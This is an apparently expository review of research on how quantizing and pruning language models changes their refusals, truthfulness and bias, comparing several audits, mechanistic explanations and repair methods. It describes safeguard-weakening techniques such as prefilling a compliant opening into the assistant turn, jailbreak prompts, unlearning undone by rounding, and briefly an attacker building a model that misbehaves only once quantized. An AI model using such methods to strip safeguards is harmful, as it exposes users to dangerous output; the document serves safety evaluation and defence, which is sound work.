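Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. In two more, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, quality collapsed along with safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The GGUF builds did much better at higher precision. From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, the refusal rate, as scored by a judge model, changed by at most 2.73 points. The largest change was 8.18 points at Q3_K_S and 16.36 at Q2_K, compared with 51.36 for GPTQ and 56.82 for AWQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest precision that passed throughout.

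Builds with higher quality scores (BERTScore) tended to refuse more in three models and less in the other three. Each model had only a handful of builds, so these correlations are imprecise. Kadadekar accepts this and bases the argument on the ten builds in the table.

Some of those ten are stronger evidence than others. The definition allows quality to rise by any amount, but a build whose BERTScore rises by 8 points has clearly changed. A developer who investigated large changes in either direction would have noticed four of the nine. In the other five, quality changed by no more than 2 points in either direction, while refusal fell by 12 to 23 points. Those losses are smaller but harder to detect.

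Which builds make the list also depends on how refusal is measured. Kadadekar measured it with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases and with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. The table's figures evidently come from the phrase-matching program. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build moved by more than 8.18 points, so the one on the list would not have been flagged under the 10-point rule. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category. Agreement was 91.1% on AdvBench but only 73.8% on TruthfulQA, and no human labeled the replies.

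The differences between formats may partly come from the inference engines. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ files in separate software. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama's default settings, such as its repetition penalty, can change a model's scores by themselves. Such differences might help explain why BERTScore rose so sharply in builds that should have been slightly worse than their originals.

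These doubts concern the cause and exact size of the losses. One build that keeps its quality but loses many refusals is enough to disprove the claim that retained quality guarantees retained safety. Another example comes from a different kind of quantization, in which the engine rounds the intermediate results it caches for earlier tokens (the key-value, or KV, cache) and leaves the weights unchanged. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals this way, while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

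Kadadekar also looked for an early warning in the wording of refusals. An intact model usually opens its refusals with one of a few stock phrases. Builds that lost refusals tended to vary their openings more and write longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines the changes in four features: how often the most common opening appears, how many distinct openings there are, how evenly the model uses them, and how long the refusals are. The index gives more weight to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

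With a cutoff of 0.10, the index rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low risk and flagged all ten dangerous ones for direct testing. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using these same builds, so catching all ten is weak evidence that the index would work on other models, and he advises recalibrating it before wider use. The index would save only a modest amount of work, because a tester must first collect the build's replies to harmful prompts, which is much of the work of a direct safety test.

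### Audits with smaller, mixed or opposite results

The first large study, by Hong and colleagues (2024), tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) summarizes it as finding moderate quantization largely benign.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, using six models to judge about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine, the 4-bit version gave harmful replies no more often than the 16-bit original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards and whose rate of harmful replies rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, made decisions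 much less stable in vulnerable models, but quantization did not systematically add to that effect.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found even less change. They gave 313 forbidden requests to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. The share of harmful replies stayed the same or fell in every model when it was quantized to NF4. Qwen3-8B's share fell from 6.7% to 5.4%, and its refusal rate rose from 75.4% to 78.9%.

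Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on all 520 AdvBench requests. On average, quantizing to NF4 lowered the refusal rate by 3.6 percentage points and raised harmful compliance by 2.6, but the effect varied widely between models. By an automatic count, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points and Gemma 3 1B's by 6.2, while four of the others changed by 1.2 points or less.

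One of those four was Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the worst losses in Kadadekar's table. Its refusal rate fell by 0.4 points in NF4, whereas Kadadekar, also testing partly on AdvBench, recorded drops of 62 points in AWQ and 68 in GPTQ. Storing this model's weights in 4 bits is therefore not enough to destroy its refusals. AWQ is not generally so harmful either, given Prasad and Pal's results. Either Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ files were badly damaged, or something about how they were run caused the drops.

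No quantization method was safest for every model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested quantized builds of two models on 1,067 difficult questions and used another model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge whether each reply was safe.

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Mistral 7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
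| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits was also a poor guide to safety, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM build gave safe replies more often than its 4-bit QuIP# build. Five linguists who rated some of the Llama builds judged 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the QUIK build and 13.5% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. Another 6.3% of the replies from that 2-bit build were gibberish or repetition. A later version of the audit covers 66 builds. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports that this version again found no method consistently safest.

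*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every quantization method tested made Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B less safe. The original Llama gave harmful replies to 0.3% of AdvBench requests under ordinary sampling settings, while its 4-bit AWQ build gave them to 42.4% under settings chosen to break the model's safeguards. The original gave harmful replies to 29.8% under those same settings, so quantization added about 13 points, less than half of what the sampling settings added. Gemma's rate rose from 9.4% to 17.9%.

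The other three methods in that study also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples. After fine-tuning on ten harmless conversations, Llama's 4-bit builds gave harmful replies to between 17% and 42% of requests, and its 8-bit builds to between 15% and 42%. Since 8-bit rounding causes far smaller errors than 4-bit rounding, the fine-tuning probably weakened refusal more than the rounding did. When the ten examples were harmful, the 4-bit rates rose to between 71% and 85%. A user who downloads one of these builds cannot tell from the file format which examples were used to fine-tune it.

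Quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* tested a default mlx-lm build of Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts. The build complied with 34.8% of them, and the original model with 45.0%. Further experiments traced the change to the specific pattern of rounding errors. The build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rate of the AWQ build of the same model fell by 23 points.

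### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in almost every part of their design.

| Audit | Models | 4-bit formats | Judges | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, with 1 to 7 billion weights | AWQ, GPTQ, Q4_K_M | Phrase matching, two models | Refusal down 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds; under 3 points' change in Q4_K_M |
| Prasad and Pal | 9, from six families | AWQ | Six models | Harmful replies level or down in 7 of 9 |
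| Prosvirnin and colleagues | 6, with 1.7 to 9 billion | NF4 | One specialized model | Harmful replies level or down in all 6 |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8, under 2 billion | NF4 | Two people, phrase matching, two models | Refusal down 3.6 points on average |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 2, with 7 and 8 billion | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | Five people, one model | Safe replies between 0.2 points up and 8.6 down |
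| Chen and colleagues | 2, with 7 billion | AWQ, and three methods with fine-tuning | Automatic | Harmful replies up 9 to 13 points with AWQ |

Studies disagree partly because they use different prompts. AdvBench requests are short and blatantly harmful, and a well-trained model refuses nearly all of them. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 99.8% at 16 bits, so a modest weakening of refusal might not show. Jailbreaks and ambiguous questions leave a model closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, where rounding can change its response in either direction.

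According to the jailbreak study above, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in sixteen models that quantization shrinks decision margins more for some kinds of decision than for others, rather than simply adding random noise. A build will probably refuse less if margins shrink most on harmful requests, but the main effect could be extra refusals if they shrink most on borderline harmless ones. Two audits of the same build could then find opposite changes in refusal because they used different prompts.

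Tests also differ in whether the model begins its own reply. Park and colleagues (2026) used the chat format to write the opening words of a compliant answer into the assistant's turn, leaving the model to continue. A build can pass an ordinary refusal test and fail this one, because the tester has replaced the words in which the model would normally have refused. Among GGUF builds, failures at 2 bits were mostly in the smallest models.

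The method of counting refusals can create an apparent effect by itself. Abbas and colleagues write the rate that a detector records as

recorded rate = *s* × π + (1 − *c*) × (1 − π)

where π is the true refusal rate, *s* is the share of real refusals that the detector recognizes, and *c* is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. Suppose both versions refuse 90% of requests and the detector never counts a compliant reply as a refusal. If it recognizes 95% of the original's refusals but only 75% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, the recorded rate falls from 85.5% to 67.5%. The model's willingness to refuse hasn't changed at all.

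Phrase matching can easily miss refusals. The first detector that Abbas and colleagues tried found only a third of the refusals in a deliberately difficult sample. It missed one model family's refusals because they used curly apostrophes, and others because they came after a long introduction. A corrected version found 80%. Across all eight models, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, but about 1.1 points of that drop were refusals it had failed to recognize.

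The lower figure of 3.6 points is based on 100 replies labeled by two people, who often disagreed. It also depends on the assumption that the detector makes mistakes equally often before and after quantization. If the two error rates differed by 3.6 points, there might be no real drop.

The same objection applies to Kadadekar's dangerous builds, because the wording of their refusals had become more varied. On one Mistral build, the phrase matcher and the judge model differed by 65 points. Changed wording might explain some losses near the 10-point threshold, but not the largest ones, because the judge, which reads the whole reply, also recorded drops of more than 50 points.

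### Truthfulness, bias and needless refusals

Abbas and colleagues measured needless refusals with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The overall refusal rate across eight models rose only from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% in NF4. But the rate rose 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell 15.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

TruthfulQA scores did not change significantly for any of the eight models. On HaluEval, where a model chooses between a correct answer and a false one, three models improved and three got worse. On BBQ questions where the text does not give the answer and "unknown" is correct, one model improved by 2.6 points and one fell by 0.8. In these tests the models choose among prepared answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of what they would write.

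Some of these effects depend on the scoring rule. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, or list the answers under letters and compare the probabilities of the letters. Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to NF4 raised its HaluEval accuracy by 9.8 points under full-answer scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. Quantization had changed the model's bias toward the first answer listed, as it did in all eight models. When the correct answer is always listed first, a change in that bias looks like a change in truthfulness.

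Multiple-choice safety tests can also completely miss a loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had been deliberately modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It gave safe replies 63.3% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the original. Both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

The evidence on social bias is mixed. Abbas and colleagues cite early work suggesting that quantization can reduce measured bias, and later studies in which the effect varied by type of bias and by group. They also cite a finding that apparent reductions often coincide with the model declining to answer more questions, which lowers the bias score even if its remaining answers are no fairer.

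### Larger models and other languages

Most of the tested models are small and open-weight. At least four of the six audits in the table tested no model above 8 billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying that study's results to models with 13 billion or more. Larger models might be less affected, as larger reward models were in the tests by Shewale and colleagues, but among the three SmolLM2 models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the largest lost the most refusals.

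The largest models whose refusals have been measured were tested in work on the KV cache. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* identified refusals with WildGuard, a specialized classifier. Phrase matching was unreliable here too, because Yi 1.5 9B's tokenizer sometimes inserted spaces that split phrases such as "I cannot".

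Tests of bias after quantization have begun to include newer models, such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026). *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, 2026) found that safety losses were especially large in languages other than English, so English-only tests may understate the damage.

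None of these audits covers a leading proprietary model. Companies that serve such models may also round their weights or caches to save money, but outsiders would need access to both the rounded and unrounded versions to measure the effect on refusals.

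## Why quantized copies of equal size and quality behave differently

Two 4-bit builds of the same model can be the same size and predict ordinary text about equally well, yet one may refuse noticeably less than the original while the other does not. One possible explanation is that refusal is fragile, so any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding disturbs it. Each model would then have its own typical response to rounding, whatever the format, and audits would disagree because they tested different models. The other possibility is that the outcome depends on which weights were rounded up, which were rounded down, and by how much. A result for one build would then be weak evidence about another build of the same model.

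Ege Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026) tested the two explanations by changing weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

To find a reliable shift in behavior to explain, Kaya first compared builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals on identical prompts, and another model judged the replies. In the "forced start", the reply to each of 562 harmful requests began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the model continued from there. In the "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its replies from the beginning.

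The 8-bit builds served as a control because they changed some verdicts but changed no overall rate by more than 1.2 points. They predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but at most 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' replies word for word.

Two of the default 4-bit builds did shift. After a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. The judge's verdict changed on 101 prompts, 68 toward harm and 33 away from it. Kaya also labeled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The two estimates differ largely because a 128-token limit cut off many replies just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted these as harmful while the judge often did not. The evidence that harmful replies increased is strong, but the size of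 the increase remains uncertain.

Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift after a forced start. The drop in its compliance with jailbreaks mentioned earlier came in the free start and was 10.3 points, with 54 prompts going from compliance to refusal and 13 going the other way. Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. Its compliance rose by 10 points on an earlier batch of 200 jailbreaks, but by only 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts.

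Llama's 4-bit build seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style rather than safer. Its refusal rate for harmless requests in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its rate for plainly worded harmless requests stayed near 17%. This comparison was not in the registered plan, and the evidence is moderate (p = 0.017 before correction for multiple tests). The drop in compliance almost disappeared when Kaya made the replies to the 400 jailbreaks begin with "Sure, here is", so the drop depends on how the model opens its reply.

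### Errors of the same size in other patterns

To find the cause of the two shifts, Kaya subtracted the original weights *W* from the rounded ones to get the rounding error *E*, then built new 16-bit models from *W* and altered versions of *E*. The table gives each model's change in compliance, in percentage points.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
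| *W* + *E* | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| *W* − *E* (mirror) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| *W* + shuffled *E*, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| *W* + random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

*W* + *E* has the same weights as the 4-bit build but runs in 16-bit arithmetic. It reproduces both shifts, so the 4-bit kernels did not cause them. The mirror changes each weight by exactly as much as rounding did, but in the opposite direction. Shuffling reassigns the rounding errors among the weights in each group of 64. The random noise matches only the total size of the rounding error in each row.

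The mirror, the shuffled errors and the noise did not all make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, as they would have if any disturbance of this size had that effect. The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both compatible with zero. The mirror's estimated effect had the opposite sign to the real build's in both models, though neither mirror result is significant by itself.

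The mirror also allows a rough division of each shift into a part that reverses with the error and a part that doesn't:

reversing part = (real − mirror) / 2

fixed part = (real + mirror) / 2

The two parts are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen, and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift may therefore be a general response to disturbance. Llama's shuffled versions also lean toward refusal, by 4.8 points on average.

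A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose each weight *i* has a sensitivity *s*ᵢ, meaning how much compliance changes when that weight increases slightly. Then

shift ≈ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the weight's rounding error. Take the four errors from the earlier rounding example, −0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.04, and invent sensitivities of −1, 2, 1 and −3. The sum is 0.18. Reversing the errors gives −0.18, and halving them gives 0.09. Reordering them as 0.02, −0.04, −0.02 and 0.01 gives −0.15, but the average over all 24 possible orders is less than 0.01. Random errors of the right size thus cause shifts in both directions that average out, while each particular set of errors has a definite effect.

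A random disturbance can evidently shift refusal about as much as rounding can. One of Llama's noise versions raised compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The real rounding errors had larger effects than all six random versions in both models, but this doesn't show that rounding error is a special kind of error. If it were similar to the six random disturbances, it would still have the largest effect about one time in seven, and Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the size of the error does not determine the direction of the shift.

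*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared rounding with noise of equal power on another task, multiple-choice questions. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy was 11.9 points higher after rounding than after noise. In a model with 0.6 billion, accuracy was 38.6% after one draw of noise and 33.4% after another, and the result for rounding fell between them, so a single draw is an unreliable baseline. The study found no simple statistic of the weights that distinguished rounding from noise. Rounding sets many weights to exactly zero, and its errors might be consistent from layer to layer, unlike noise, but nobody has tested whether either matters.

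Stronger noise may have a more consistent effect. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added three levels of noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, and all three raised the rate of harmful replies. The original gave harmful replies to only 10.7% of requests, so the rate had much more room to rise than to fall. Even so, the rate of harmful replies did not rise in line with the loss of quality. The weakest noise raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4 and the rate of harmful replies to 14.7%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less, to 9.0, but raised the rate of harmful replies to 21.0%.

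### Builds with the same number of bits

Kaya also compared real formats. The quality loss below is the average drop per token in the log-probability that a build gives to the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts.

| Build | Bits per weight | Quality loss, Qwen2.5 / Llama | Shift, Qwen2.5 | Shift, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default mlx-lm | 4.50 | 0.144 / 0.038 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
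| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 / 0.032 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed / 0.043 | excluded | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 / 0.069 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Llama's default and AWQ builds use the same number of bits and lose almost the same quality, but only the default build's behavior shifted. MXFP4 lost the most quality in both models, yet it left Qwen's rate of harmful replies unchanged and cut Llama's compliance by 16 points. The Q4_K_M builds, made and run with llama.cpp, didn't significantly change either model's behavior. Their extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this, because an mlx-lm build of Qwen with 5 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points.

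The half-strength error is the strongest evidence against using quality as a guide to behavior. It reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points with a quality loss of only 0.005, a loss that an ordinary check would probably miss.

Different quantizers produce errors that point in different directions. The cosine similarity between two sets of errors is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. It was about 0.3 between GPTQ and the default format, and about 0.1 between MXFP4 and the default format. Two formats may therefore do badly on the same texts, as Chang and colleagues showed, while one makes the model refuse more and the other makes it refuse less. They can also differ in ways that a refusal test won't detect. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B showed no apparent change in refusals, but in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts it failed to stop at the end of its turn and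 wrote a new message from the user.

The study tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using greedy decoding and one short reply per prompt. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled only the forced-start replies. All other labels came from a 4-bit model, which undercounted harm when compared with Kaya's labels. The study shows that builds of one model can differ, but not how often they do.

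### What changes inside the model

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer updates. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the space of these states. To estimate it, a researcher averages the states for harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

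Erasing this component from the states makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

The evidence suggests that quantization does not damage refusal by rotating this direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) repeated both interventions on LLM.int8() and AWQ builds of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both still worked, and the most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original models. Kadadekar found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the original and quantized models' directions in all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, including those that had lost more than half their refusals.

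A build could keep the direction but move less far along it when it reads a harmful request. Kaya found some support for this: just before the reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's state was 0.80 lower along the direction than the original's, while the 4-bit Llama's was 0.13 higher than its original's. The mirror versions moved the other way, as expected. But movement along the direction is at best part of the explanation. Several other builds of Qwen moved down nearly as far without becoming more compliant, and in Llama, doubling the error produced the largest rise in refusals but lowered the state's position.

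Another possible explanation is quantization error in a small set of "safety neurons", individual units in a layer that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Kadadekar picked the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest difference and found that they had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. The same was true of builds that kept their refusals, so this doesn't explain why some builds fail. Changes in the model's confidence, and in how spread out its first-token probabilities were, didn't identify the dangerous builds either. But with only eleven quantized builds, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

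Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found that the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were the ones the original model held most weakly, meaning those with the smallest margins. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found a similar pattern for social bias, with uncertain responses the most likely to change. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score.

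Margins only partly explain how behavior changes. Razan and Shivam found more flips than random noise would cause, and so did Shewale and colleagues, who used a chat model as a judge. That model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed decisions even when the margin was three to five times the typical error. A small margin also shows only that a decision is easy to change. Whether a build refuses more or less overall depends on how its errors align with the sensitivities of many such decisions.

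The spread of the margins may determine how suddenly refusal fails. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* models refusal as a threshold on a weighted sum of the internal state. If one layer determines every refusal, the margins should all be similar, so a small increase in error can overturn most refusals at once. The margins vary more if many layers contribute independently, and refusals then disappear gradually. The paper analyzes errors in cached values, but the same reasoning could apply to errors in weights.

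### When rounding undoes fine-tuning

Developers often change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which moves each weight only slightly. If the rounding step is 0.1, a weight that fine-tuning moves from 0.30 to 0.33 still rounds to 0.3. When this happens to most weights, quantizing the fine-tuned model produces nearly the same file as quantizing the original.

The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove specific knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to preserve general ability, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows how closely models reproduced the novels'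 text, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one method that also trained on related material to preserve ability.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row shows that rounding does not create the knowledge, so the unlearned model still contained it. Rounding removed the small changes that had suppressed it. GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding on the news articles. The 8-bit models kept their unlearning because the 8-bit step is 16 times smaller, so a much smaller change can move a weight to a new value.

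Rounding doesn't erase every small change, however. A weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.37 goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after rounding. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the share that cross one is

share crossing ≈ |δ| / Δ

where δ is the change from fine-tuning and Δ is the step. A change of 0.03 with a step of 0.1 carries about 30% of weights across, and each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.03. The argument explains why most weights return to their old values, but not why the old behavior returns so completely. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a further reason. It traces the failure to a few directions in which forgetting is extremely sensitive to the weights, so that rounding noise along them can undo it.

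Most remedies make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. In the example above, this cut the 4-bit model's reproduction of the novels from 66.0 to 0.0, but its score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 53.2 to 43.2. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights, trained two small matrices whose product is added to them, and quantized the result. This method tolerates a much higher learning rate. In the best case, the 4-bit model's score on knowledge it should keep rose from 50.2 to 58.1. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers and counts how many move a weight by at least half a step.

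Safety training also changes weights by relatively small amounts, so rounding might erase some of it. But if erasure were the main effect, 4-bit builds would generally become more like the model before safety training and refuse less. Llama-3.2-3B refused more, and many audits found no loss. Erasure is more plausible when a safeguard was added late, through short, gentle fine-tuning.

An attacker can exploit rounding errors by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

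### Repairing a build and training for robustness

The *Q-resafe* study by Chen and colleagues includes a method for repairing a quantized model. The original and the quantized copy answer a set of prompts, and training then makes the copy more likely to give the original's answer and less likely to give its own. The method updates only the weights with the highest importance scores. Each score is the size of the weight times its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight. The method recalculates the scores during training and stores the changes in the copy's low-precision format.

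For 4-bit Llama 2 7B, updating the top 60% of weights cut harmful replies from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU hours, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Updating all weights gave 1.6% and took 2.1 hours. Updating only 20% left the rate at 13.9%, so refusal in this copy evidently depended on more than a small set of weights. The repair was less complete at 2 bits, where 12.4% of replies were still harmful.

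Repairing a build's refusals can move it further from the original in other respects. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the original scored 6.65, the unrepaired build 6.4 and the repaired one 7.1, so the training had changed more than refusal. The method also always treats the original's answer as the better one, so applying it to the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B would teach that build to comply with more jailbreaks. That is the right result if the aim is to match the original, but not if the aim is to make the model as safe as possible.

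*Q-realign* (2026) quantizes models that fine-tuning has made less safe and repairs their safety in the same step. It adjusts each layer's quantization settings so that the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests separate clearly again. This takes 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card.

Developers can also try to make refusal sturdier before anyone quantizes the model. Ordinary training reduces a loss *f*, a measure of how far the model is from the desired behavior, at the current weights θ. Liu and colleagues add a short stage that tests the loss at slightly disturbed weights:

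estimated slope = {[*f*(θ + β*v*) − *f*(θ − β*v*)] / 2β} × *v*

Here *v* is a random direction and β sets the size of the disturbance. Following this slope downhill over many random directions lowers the average loss near θ, so a disturbed model should behave more like an undisturbed one. Liu and colleagues first put Llama 3 8B through 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then applied this extra stage to the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding. They used a specialized classifier to measure the share of harmful replies.

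| Precision | Original | After ordinary training | After the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and intermediate values | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement with 4-bit weights. The extra stage helped more under harsher rounding and added only 13% to the training time. A version that skipped choosing the sensitive layers did better with 4-bit weights (5.7%) but worse when the intermediate values were also in 4 bits (19.7%). Liu and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

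If the training works as intended, it reduces the sensitivities *s*ᵢ instead of correcting one build's errors. It should then give some protection in any format, whereas a *Q-resafe* patch applies only to the build it was trained for.

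## What pruning and layer removal do to behavior

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, while pruning either sets some weights to zero, usually leaving the rest unchanged, or deletes whole layers. Depending on what the engineer removes, a pruned model may refuse far fewer or far more harmful requests than the original.

### Choosing what to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. The Wanda method, like AWQ, also takes the inputs into account, multiplying the size of each weight by the size of its input. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give the formula as

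importance = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the overall size of that input across some sample text. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest importance. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to offset the loss, much as GPTQ does after rounding.

The table shows a layer with two outputs and four inputs, whose values are 1, 1, 1 and 10. The first row of weights comes from the earlier rounding example. Each method removes half the weights.

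| Version | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12, −0.31, 0.68, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.20, −0.10, −0.03 | 0.89, 0.30 |
| Magnitude | 0, −0.31, 0.68, 0 | 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.70 |
| Wanda | 0, 0, 0.68, 0.04 | 0.50, 0, 0, −0.03 | 1.08, 0.20 |
| Wanda's choice, with compensation | 0, 0, 0.678, 0.021 | 0.501, 0, 0, −0.020 | 0.89, 0.30 |

Compensation works perfectly here only because there is a single set of inputs. Real sample text supplies many thousands, and no single adjustment compensates perfectly for all of them. The ranking of the three methods is still typical. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), removing half the weights of Llama 2 13B raised its perplexity from 4.57 to 6.37 with magnitude pruning, 5.47 with Wanda and 5.34 with SparseGPT.

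Setting weights to zero doesn't automatically make a model smaller or faster. Rath and Maliakkal found no saving in storage or time on Apple hardware, since a zero in an ordinary weight file takes as much space as any other number. NVIDIA chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, such as two in every four weights (2:4), which all the pruned versions in the table satisfy.

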